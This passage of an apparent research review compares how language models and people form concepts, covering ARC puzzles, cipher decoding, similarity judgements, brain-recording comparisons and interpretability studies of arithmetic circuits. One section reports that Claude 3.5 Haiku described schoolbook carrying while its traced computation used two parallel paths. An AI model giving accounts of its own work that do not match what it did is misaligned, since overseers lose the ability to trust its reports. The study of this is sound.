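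Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in puzzles where the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three table of digits. When the gap was always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81 per cent and people scored 72 per cent. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4's score fell to 48 per cent, while people scored 77 per cent. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, and replacing the digits with symbols did not hurt its performance. It may have done better with the gap in the corner because the puzzle then becomes a text to continue, which is what language models are trained to do.

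These results are evidence that people and the GPT models solved the puzzles differently, but the comparison favoured people, who worked through a practice puzzle and saw its solution, while the models received no example. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to an earlier version of the criticism by arguing that the altered puzzles mostly tested whether a model could count its way through an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run a short program to do the counting, it solved such puzzles about as well as people.

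Researchers can also change a detail of a familiar problem that should reverse the answer. In a classic test of whether children understand other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child who understands beliefs will say this person expects chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a version by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person expected chocolate.

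This looks like a memorized answer. However, Keller and Eisenmann also report a later analysis that traced many such errors to the model's failure to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly, so GPT-3.5's trouble in those cases was more with understanding transparent bags than with understanding beliefs.

### Right answers from an unintended rule

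Newer models solve many puzzles that they cannot have memorized, but they can still reach a correct answer by using a rule that no person would use. The best-known puzzles are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88 per cent on one set, while people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

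In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked the models for the rule as well as the answer, then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit.

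In one puzzle, the intended answer was the middle colour in a row. The models received each colour as a digit. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test, but for the row 3, 8, 5 it would return 5 instead of 8. In another puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini ranked the objects by size and then by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two.

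o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles at its medium reasoning setting when the grids were written as digits, while people, who saw coloured pictures, solved 73 per cent. Beger and colleagues found that even the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. The models' stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what they did, because the answer followed from the rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases checked.

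This is some of the better evidence that models sort things differently from people, since anyone who knows Claude's rule can predict where Claude will go wrong. It is less clear that the difference lies in the models, because it may come from the digits, as may Gemini's numerical rule in the orientation puzzle. Researchers could test this by giving people the digits, or by assigning digits to colours at random in every example, so that a rule about the size of the digits would no longer fit.

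When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 solved only about 6 per cent of them without extra tools, yet a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or could not carry out a rule they had stated correctly. Scores alone therefore understated the models' grasp of the concepts with pictures, whereas they overstated it with digits.

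A solver who has the right rule should also be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best of the open models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It solved 83 per cent of grids that involved finding centres, but only 33 per cent of those that involved counting and 36 per cent of those that involved telling same from different.

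The model may have known the right rule in some of the puzzles where it didn't get all ten grids right. A solver who knew the rule but copied 5 per cent of grids wrongly would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. Slips at that rate can't explain a figure of 23 per cent, so the model probably often worked from a partial rule. Mondorf and colleagues give no human scores for the new puzzles, and people might also find some of them hard. *PotARCin* (2026) adapts the tasks of Mancoridis and colleagues to ARC puzzles, so that a model has to show its grasp of a rule in several ways, not only by filling in a grid.

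Mondorf and colleagues also compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples from different puzzles. They measured how often a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle that shared some property with it than to those of one that did not. Chance would give 50 per cent. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73 per cent for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65 per cent for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept. The model therefore seems to group the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by ideas such as "inside and outside".

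People might group the puzzles the same way. An independent annotator named the intended concept of almost every puzzle, but chose from a list of the 16 concepts and might have sorted the puzzles by operation without it. Mondorf and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles. They suggest shifting the activations for one puzzle towards another group to see whether the model's answer changes.

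### Mistakes that the training task predicts

Researchers found most of these differences only after testing a model. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried to predict them from the fact that language models are trained to predict text. A model trained this way should do better at tasks that often appear online. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

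Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. If each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, "cat" becomes "png", and moving each letter another 13 places recovers the word. The procedure is the same whether or not the message makes sense. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that are no harder to apply.

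This account lets us predict a model's behaviour in new cases, which a list of failures does not. But the difference between models and people may be one of degree. People decoding a message in a hurry also guess the end of a familiar sentence, and tired proofreaders see the word they expect instead of the one on the page. A preference for likely text also seems less like a concept than a habit that interferes with whatever concept of a cipher the model has.

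McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). Training for reasoning had reduced the effect. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words.

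### Failures that disappear

If a difference between models and people shrinks as models improve, it was probably at least partly due to a lack of ability. Such differences can shrink quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, places the solver in small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the same standard software.

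GPT-6 Astra's improvement shows that a failure counts as evidence of a different perspective only if it persists in models that can otherwise do the task. Without that requirement, a researcher in April 2026 could have concluded that language models had no concept of a goal they must discover for themselves, and would have had to withdraw the conclusion within six months. The improvement doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra plays as people do, since Beger and colleagues found high scores that rested on unintended rules.

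GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same test on the same day, with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game. Since the model was the same in both cases, more than a third of the possible score depended on the software used with it.

### What makes a comparison fair

Psychologists would call that gap a difference in performance rather than competence. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that studies of machines often ignore this distinction and so mistake superficial differences for deep ones. He recommends giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, and adapting tasks to each. His experiment with Zhou on adversarial images did the second by making people choose from a machine's labels.

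Adapting a task to each solver can make comparisons misleading, because people and models no longer take the same test. In ConceptARC, for example, people saw pictures and models read digits. Giving both the same test can be just as misleading, however, because reading digits is routine for a language model and tedious for a person.

Millière and Rathkopf identify two forms of anthropocentric bias in such comparisons. The first, auxiliary oversight, is to treat a failure as proof that a model lacks a competence, when the obstacle may have been something else, such as unclear instructions or too little room to compute. The GPT models' trouble with altered alphabets may be an example, if counting was the obstacle. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model is really competent because it succeeds by a method people don't use.

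Claude's rule about the second smallest digit would fail on a row such as 3, 8, 5, where the second smallest digit is 5 but the middle one is 8. This second charge doesn't apply to rejecting the rule for that reason, but it would apply to rejecting a rule only because it was unlike a person's. If a model found the middle colour by a strange calculation that worked for every row, it would be chauvinism to deny that the model had the concept of a middle.

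Keller and Eisenmann accept that language models differ from people in their senses, training and hardware, but deny that this rules out understanding. They answer the common objection that the models only learn to predict text by comparing training to evolution, which rewards little more than survival and reproduction yet produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also object to treating abilities as all or nothing, since people also vary in how well they judge what others believe.

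Their argument removes a bad reason for denying that models understand, but it doesn't establish that they do. It also allows that a model could understand a subject well but divide it into different concepts than people do. Such a model could score well on tests of understanding, so low scores are a poor way to look for one.

### A model fitted to human choices

Close agreement with people can also mislead. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama on more than 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people whose records were not in its training data. In nearly all the experiments, it did so better than the specialized models psychologists had built for them. It also predicted choices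 well in some experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a general theory of human thinking. If they are right, a language model needs only some further training to weigh options much as people do, and the differences between ordinary models and people are fairly shallow.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025) by removing the instructions that told participants what to do. A model that relied on understanding the task should then predict poorly, but Centaur still predicted people's choices well. Liu and Ding also tried replacing the instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not reliably answer "J", and on some tasks it still predicted the original choices better than the specialized models did.

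Centaur could do this because people's choices follow patterns that have little to do with what a task is about. Someone who has picked the left of two slot machines nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a program can learn this without representing what a slot machine is. Centaur may still use the instructions to some extent, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it represents the tasks as people do. A better test would be to change the instructions so that people choose differently, for example by saying that the machines now take money instead of paying it out, and see whether Centaur's predictions change as people's choices do.

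## Similarity judgements and brain recordings

Centaur could predict people's choices without understanding the tasks because very different processes can lead to the same choice. Similarity judgements reveal more than choices do about how a system divides things up. A hundred objects form 4,950 pairs, and a researcher who knows how similar a system judges each pair to be can compare its arrangement of the objects with a person's.

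### Comparing two tables of distances

Neuroscientists call the usual method representational similarity analysis. The researcher builds one table of the distances between all pairs of items for people, using their ratings or brain recordings, and another for a model, using its answers or activations, then correlates the two tables. Neurons and network units have no obvious correspondence, but the method doesn't need one because it compares how each system relates the items, such as whether it treats a robin as more like a sparrow than like a spoon.

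A high correlation can hide a systematic difference. Suppose people and a model judge how far apart four words are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| goat, bat | 2 | 3 |
| coat, hat | 2 | 3 |
| goat, coat | 9 | 7 |
| bat, hat | 9 | 7 |
| goat, hat | 9 | 9 |
| bat, coat | 9 | 9 |

The two columns correlate at 0.94, mainly because both separate animals from clothes. But the model also rates words as more similar when they are spelled alike. These people would have no reason to rate a goat as more like a coat than like a hat, but the model would do so every time. Adding more animals and clothes would not reveal this difference, because the contrast between the two categories would still dominate the correlation.

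In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) demonstrates the problem using a simulated brain that registers an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. One simulated model kept only the two positions and another kept only size, angle and colour, so they shared no properties. Both scored 0.99 on one standard measure of similarity to the brain, as did a model that kept all five properties. Correlating tables of distances separated the three models better, with scores of 0.57, 0.72 and 0.97, but it is impossible to tell from those scores which properties a model lacks. Kamitani proposes testing one kind of change at a time, for example whether moving an object has corresponding effects on the brain and the model.

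### Picking the odd one out

Similarity ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's 7 may be another's 5. Many researchers therefore show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who is shown a robin, a sparrow and a spoon and picks the spoon has implied that the two birds are the most similar pair.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices from a language model and a multimodal model. The choices covered 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about a billion triplets. To summarize the choices, a program gave each object a list of 66 numbers and adjusted the lists until they predicted which objects a model would keep together. Each position in the list is a dimension, which people can often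 name by looking at the objects with the highest values. Those objects may all be animals, for example, or all be kinds of food.

Many of the dimensions resembled those that the same method finds in human choices. The lists also corresponded to activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of objects are similar to people's in fundamental ways, though not identical. People combined an object's appearance with its meaning, while the models relied more on meaning.

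*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), by Florian Mahner and colleagues, examined VGG-16, a 2014 network that classifies images but cannot answer questions. For each set of three images, the researchers found the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. The dimensions underlying the network's choices were mostly visual, whereas people gave more weight to what the objects were.

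Mahner and colleagues also found that many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but differed substantially from the human ones when compared directly. People might label a dimension "animal" because its top ten images are all animals, even if it ranks a furry rug above a snake. The names in Du and colleagues' study call for similar caution, since people also supplied those by looking at examples.

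Both studies found that the systems weigh properties differently from humans, but the systems didn't share one way of weighing them. The differences also have fairly ordinary explanations, since a language model learns about objects mostly from descriptions and VGG-16 had only pixels and labels. Training on human judgements can reduce such differences, as it did for the image networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted. The human choices came from thousands of people, each of whom judged a small share of the triplets, so both studies compared a model with an average that may not match any individual.

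### Whether models compress more than people

Categories save effort because someone who knows that an animal is a bird can guess a good deal about it. They also discard detail, since a penguin and a robin are both birds. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models and people differ in how they balance saving effort against keeping detail. The researchers compared category judgements from classic psychology experiments with clusters of the numbers that models assign to the same words.

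The clusters matched the human categories better than chance. But the distances inside the models only weakly reflected people's judgements of typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the words with a formula of the form

L = complexity + β × distortion.

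Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, needed to specify an item's category. Distortion is how widely the items in each category spread out, and β sets how much distortion counts toward L. Putting eight words in one category gives zero complexity but high distortion. Splitting them into two categories of four gives one bit of complexity and moderate distortion, while giving each word its own category gives three bits and zero distortion. A lower L means more efficient compression.

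The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories to gain nuance and flexibility. However, the measure favours the models. Human categories don't come with coordinates, so researchers have to measure their spread using a model's coordinates, and the clustering program chooses groups that keep that spread small. Almost any grouping that people made for another purpose would do worse.

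The typicality result doesn't depend on this formula and is better evidence of a difference. But it comes largely from the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context. Later layers may distinguish a robin from a penguin more as people do, particularly in a sentence about flying.

### When a number is also a string of digits

People mostly judge the similarity of numbers by size, but a language model receives them as text. For example, 199 is much closer in size to 200 than to 999, but it shares its last two digits with 999 and no digits with 200.

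In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of whole numbers. A combination of two distances explained the ratings. One was the difference in size on a logarithmic scale, where 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. The other was edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

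Suppose we combine the two distances after dividing each by 3, so that both run from 0 to about 1 for numbers of up to three digits. By size, 199 is 0.001 from 200 and 0.23 from 999. By spelling, it is 1 from 200 and 0.33 from 999. An even mixture puts 199 0.50 from 200 but only 0.28 from 999, so 199 is rated more similar to 999 than to 200. With these scales, this happens whenever spelling has more than about a quarter of the weight.

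When Marjieh and colleagues specified that the items were numbers, the influence of spelling shrank but did not disappear. They also found traces of both spelling distance and numerical distance in the models' activations, and showed that mixing the two could affect a realistic decision in which only size should have mattered.

This is one of the more convincing differences in how models relate things, because it persists across contexts, allows predictions about new pairs and is visible inside the models. People understand both size and spelling, so the difference doesn't involve an alien concept. The models give weight to spelling where it is irrelevant, plausibly because they are trained on text.

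Digits also influence how people compare numbers. Shoppers tend to treat a price of 1.99 as if it were more than one cent below 2.00. Psychologists have found that people are quicker to say that 57 is larger than 42 than to say that 62 is larger than 47. Both differences are 15, but in the slower pair the smaller number has the larger last digit. Researchers would need to give many people the same pairs and instructions to find out whether the models' mixture lies outside the human range.

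### Agreement between models

If separately built models arranged things in the same way, that arrangement would be less likely to be a quirk of one system. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. They compare pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, since both are projections of one reality. They suggest that as networks grow larger and take on more tasks, fewer ways of representing the world work for every task, so networks increasingly settle on the same one.

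Huh and colleagues' main test used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then calculated the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or one to two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

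*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity score without any increase in real agreement. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and used the resulting scores as a baseline for the real score.

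After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of the overall arrangement disappeared. Items still had similar near neighbours across models, but the exact distances between them differed. Two models might both put robins near sparrows and hammers near saws, but one might place birds closer to fish and the other might place them closer to aeroplanes. Models can therefore share near neighbours and still have quite different perspectives, since a perspective also relates things that are far apart.

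Models can also agree with one another and still differ from people. Two models' distance tables can correlate at 0.9 with each other while neither correlates at all with the table for people. Many models are trained on overlapping collections of web pages by similar methods, so they may share tendencies that come from the data or the training. In the 2020 error-consistency experiment, two image networks made very similar mistakes that people did not make. Agreement between models might still reflect real structure in the world, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but only a comparison with people can show whether they use the same part of that structure.

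### Predicting neurons from models, and models from neurons

Brain recordings offer another way to compare AI systems with people and other primates. Researchers show the same pictures to a subject and an image network, then find the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches the responses of a neuron in the subject's brain. They then test how well this weighted sum predicts the neuron's responses to other pictures. Many researchers have treated accurate predictions as a sign that the network resembles the brain.

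*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026) added the opposite test, using neurons to predict each unit of a network. If the network tracks everything the neurons do and much else besides, its units will predict the neurons well, but the neurons will fail to predict many of its units.

The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area important for recognizing objects. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026), Muzellec and Kar recorded from 288 sites in two monkeys, and had the monkeys and 80 people tell apart ten kinds of object in 45 pairings. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they used 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears, chairs and faces against natural or indoor backgrounds, and 300 more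 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

The best networks explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses, yet they often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When one monkey's neurons were used to predict the other's, the results were similar in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains. They divide a network's units into "common" ones, which neurons predict well, and "unique" ones, which they predict poorly. In an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they reported that the units that neurons predicted best were better at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart.

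The unique units are a reasonable place to look for distinctions that primates do not make. But 288 sites are a tiny sample of the neurons in this area, and neurons elsewhere in the brain might track the missing information. The comparison between monkeys doesn't by itself rule this out, because it uses one small sample to predict another, whereas a network has thousands of units that can serve as predictors. A unit may also be impossible to predict because it has little effect on the network's output. To test this, researchers could switch off the unique units and see whether the network's labels change, especially on images where it and people disagree.

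In a follow-up, *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network learns. Their network learned without labels by matching two altered versions of the same photograph. They added a penalty that concentrated the variation in its activations in fewer dimensions, expecting this to make the network more like visual cortex. They then tested it against recordings they had not used in training, taken from 168 sites in macaques that had seen 3,200 images.

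In the most strongly changed networks, the neurons explained 29 per cent of the variance in the units, up from 12 per cent. Kostousov and colleagues combined the two directions into a single score,

2FR / (F + R),

where F is the share of variance that the network explains in the neurons and R is the share that the neurons explain in the network. The score is low if either share is low. It rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but if the figures of 29 and 31 per cent belong to the same networks, the formula implies that F ended at only about 33 per cent.

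The asymmetry therefore depends partly on how a network spreads information over its units. It is unclear whether the penalty removed distinctions that monkeys lack or only arranged the same distinctions more compactly. Comparing people's mistakes with those the networks make with and without the penalty would help settle this.

### How much two brains differ

A model's score for predicting brain activity means little unless we know how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its activity differs from a brain's by no more than brains differ from one another, and its behaviour also matches. The same comparison applies to judgements, where an AI's perspective counts as different only if its judgements differ from people's by more than people's differ from one another.

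Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used brain scans of eight people who had repeatedly viewed the same 515 photographs, and identified the response patterns in each person's visual cortex that recurred reliably across viewings. They then checked which of these patterns they could recover from another person's brain or from an image network. They could recover the leading patterns well from other people's brains. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted the brain responses about equally accurately but recovered different patterns. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to see as people do.

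The choice of formula for translating between a model and a brain also matters. Almost any model can seem to match a brain if the formula is very flexible, and even two monkeys' brains may seem unlike each other if it is very strict. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore bases its formula on what works between animals of the same species. By this standard, a family of networks that arrange their units on a sheet, as the cortex does, looked more brain-like than others.

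More capable networks are not necessarily more brain-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that image networks came to resemble primate vision more closely as they improved, but that this trend has levelled off on three benchmarks and in some cases reversed as networks reached or passed human accuracy. Fang (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, compared how language models and human brains represent sentence structure, and found that Google's Gemma 2 was more similar to the brain than its predecessor, while Meta's Llama 3.1 was less similar than Llama 2. These results suggest that some of the remaining differences between networks and people are not due only to a lack of ability.

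### Brain-like parts and working parts

Whether a language model looks brain-like can depend on which sentences a study uses. Most pairs of sentences use different words, so a model can match the distances between brain responses fairly well by tracking vocabulary alone. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words and mean different things. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a brain-scanning study in *eLife* which suggests that language models organize meaning differently from people when it depends on word order. Researchers can only see this difference if they separate similarity in wording from similarity in meaning, which usually go together.

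A close match between a brain and part of a model doesn't show that the model uses that part to solve a task. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 language models, tested this by removing the parts that matched best. The task was to complete a pattern of symbols. After AAABAAA, for example, the answer is B, because the first four symbols repeat. People saw icons, while the models read words or other text symbols.

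The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people did the task while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Pinier and colleagues built a table of how much the signals at the front of the scalp, recorded after each glance at a symbol, differed across eight kinds of pattern. They built the same kind of table for each of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. An attention head's brain score was the correlation between its table and the human one.

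They then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, removing more and more of them, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. Removing brain-like heads lowered accuracy by up to 12.8 percentage points more, on average, than removing random ones, with the largest gap after almost a quarter of all heads had been removed. Removing the heads that contributed most to the correct answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than random removal, with the largest gap after only an eighth had been removed.

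That contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the more damaging heads had been selected for their effect on this same task. Random heads are a fairer comparison, and the brain-like heads mattered more than random ones in 15 of the 17 models. But a head's brain score was almost unrelated to its estimated effect on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017, so the brain recordings would be almost no help in finding the parts of a model that solve these puzzles.

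Some heads, called "novelty heads", concentrated on the symbol that stood out, such as the single B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, their attention correlated with where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.37. Yet removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. Pinier and colleagues suggest that novelty heads may be a by-product of the models' design and training.

The resemblance is hard to interpret because in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that stands out is also the correct answer. People may look at it because it is unusual or because they have worked out the solution. The match with the novelty heads came mostly from these five patterns and was much weaker in the other three.

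The working heads may use a human method despite their low brain scores. The human table contained only 28 comparisons from one group of electrodes, and its signals may reflect where people looked or how hard they found a pattern, as well as how they solved it. Recordings from other brain areas might match other heads. Removing a head can also understate its importance if other heads do the same job. To learn whether the working heads follow a human method, researchers have to trace what those heads compute.

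## Methods inside the network that differ from human ones

To find out what method a network follows, researchers have to work on its activations directly, with probes and interventions.

### Reading a pattern and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text is in Spanish. The researcher feeds the model a few thousand sentences, half of them Spanish, records the activations at one layer for each sentence, and uses most of these recordings to train a probe. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as Spanish if the total is above a threshold. With only two activations, Spanish sentences might produce (5, 2) and (4, 1), and other sentences (2, 4) and (1, 3). Weights of 1 and −1 give totals of 3 for the Spanish sentences and −2 for the others, so a threshold of zero separates them.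 The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining sentences, because a probe that uses thousands of activations can separate almost any two small sets by luck.

Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Similarly, the wear on a car's tyres carries information about the roads the car has travelled, but no part of the car uses that information to steer.

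An intervention tests whether the model uses a pattern in its activations. The researcher runs the model on a Spanish sentence, replaces the pattern for Spanish with the one for French at the chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model uses the pattern, its output should change as if the sentence were French. As a control, the researcher also makes changes of the same size in random directions, since any large enough disturbance will alter the output somehow.

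In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and one of four kinds of task. They could read "Spanish" from its activations about equally often in all four. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

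The pattern was readable in four tasks but had a clear effect on only two, and the results were similar across eight passages. In the other two tasks, the model must have had another source of information about the language. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so that source may have been the unaltered activations for the passage.

### Addition by rotation

The clearest early example of an unfamiliar method came from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out how it did this.

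Remainders work like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. The network represented each number as an angle. On the clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the angle for 3.

The network represented an angle x by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It could then combine two angles by multiplication and subtraction, since

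cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and a similar rule gives the sine. To choose an answer, it scored every candidate by the cosine of the gap between the combined angle and the candidate's own angle. The cosine is 1 when there is no gap.

With a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. On the clock, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. The network therefore used several circles, with the numbers spaced differently around each. Suppose each hour is a step of 150 degrees on a second circle. The sum 8 + 7 still comes to 3, but 2 and 4 now each score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 3 a total of 2 and its neighbours a total of 0 each. The next-highest total is now 1, for the numbers 1 and 5.

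Nanda and his co-authors confirmed this by removing circles from the network. It did badly when they removed the few they had identified, and at least as well as before when they removed all the others.

Few people would add this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. The network is a real example of what Millière and Rathkopf imagined, a different method of addition without a different perspective. Larger models use related methods. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which language models arranged the weekdays and months in circles and used them for calendar arithmetic. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that several mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the same rotation.

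### A sum that the model explains differently

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute made of units that are easier to interpret, then followed which units influenced which. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other used only the final digits and computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

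The two results together give the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. The researchers found no carrying step in the computation they traced. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

So the model's explanation did not describe the computation that the researchers traced, probably because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. People's writing is full of explanations of how to add, and the model learned to produce one when asked. It developed its own procedure because training rewarded it for giving the right answer immediately.

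The mismatch doesn't show that the model was lying, because nothing in the experiment suggests that it could observe its own two paths. One false report also doesn't show that models can never describe their own processing, which researchers have tested in other ways. The method itself uses ordinary ideas, "about 90" and "ends in 5", and a shopper checking a bill might use both.

The two paths may also not be the whole method. The substitute units reproduce the original model imperfectly, and Lindsey and his co-authors said their tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model could be doing some carrying in the part they did not capture. Its mistakes might help settle this. A pupil who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit should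 sometimes be wrong by ten in either direction, even on a sum such as 32 + 45, which needs no carry.

In a longer calculation, a model can also go through the same stages as a person. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and read its activations layer by layer. The number 21 became prominent first, then 42, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that these were the depths at which each number mattered. Even so, the model may have done each addition by a method like Haiku's.

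### A pendulum in unfamiliar variables

Arithmetic has human concepts built in, since people choose the numerals and the operation. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Boyuan Chen and colleagues (2022) gave a network only video of moving objects, and it had to predict the next frames. One of the objects was a double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end.

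Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables, usually the angles of its two arms and how fast those angles are changing. The researchers trained a network to predict the video by passing each pair of frames through a narrow layer. They then estimated that the activations in that layer could vary in about 4.7 independent ways. This was reasonably close to four, so they trained another network to summarize the pendulum's state in four numbers.

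Those numbers were good enough to predict the motion, but the researchers could not fully identify them. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. When they retrained the network from scratch, it arrived at the same number of variables but different ones.

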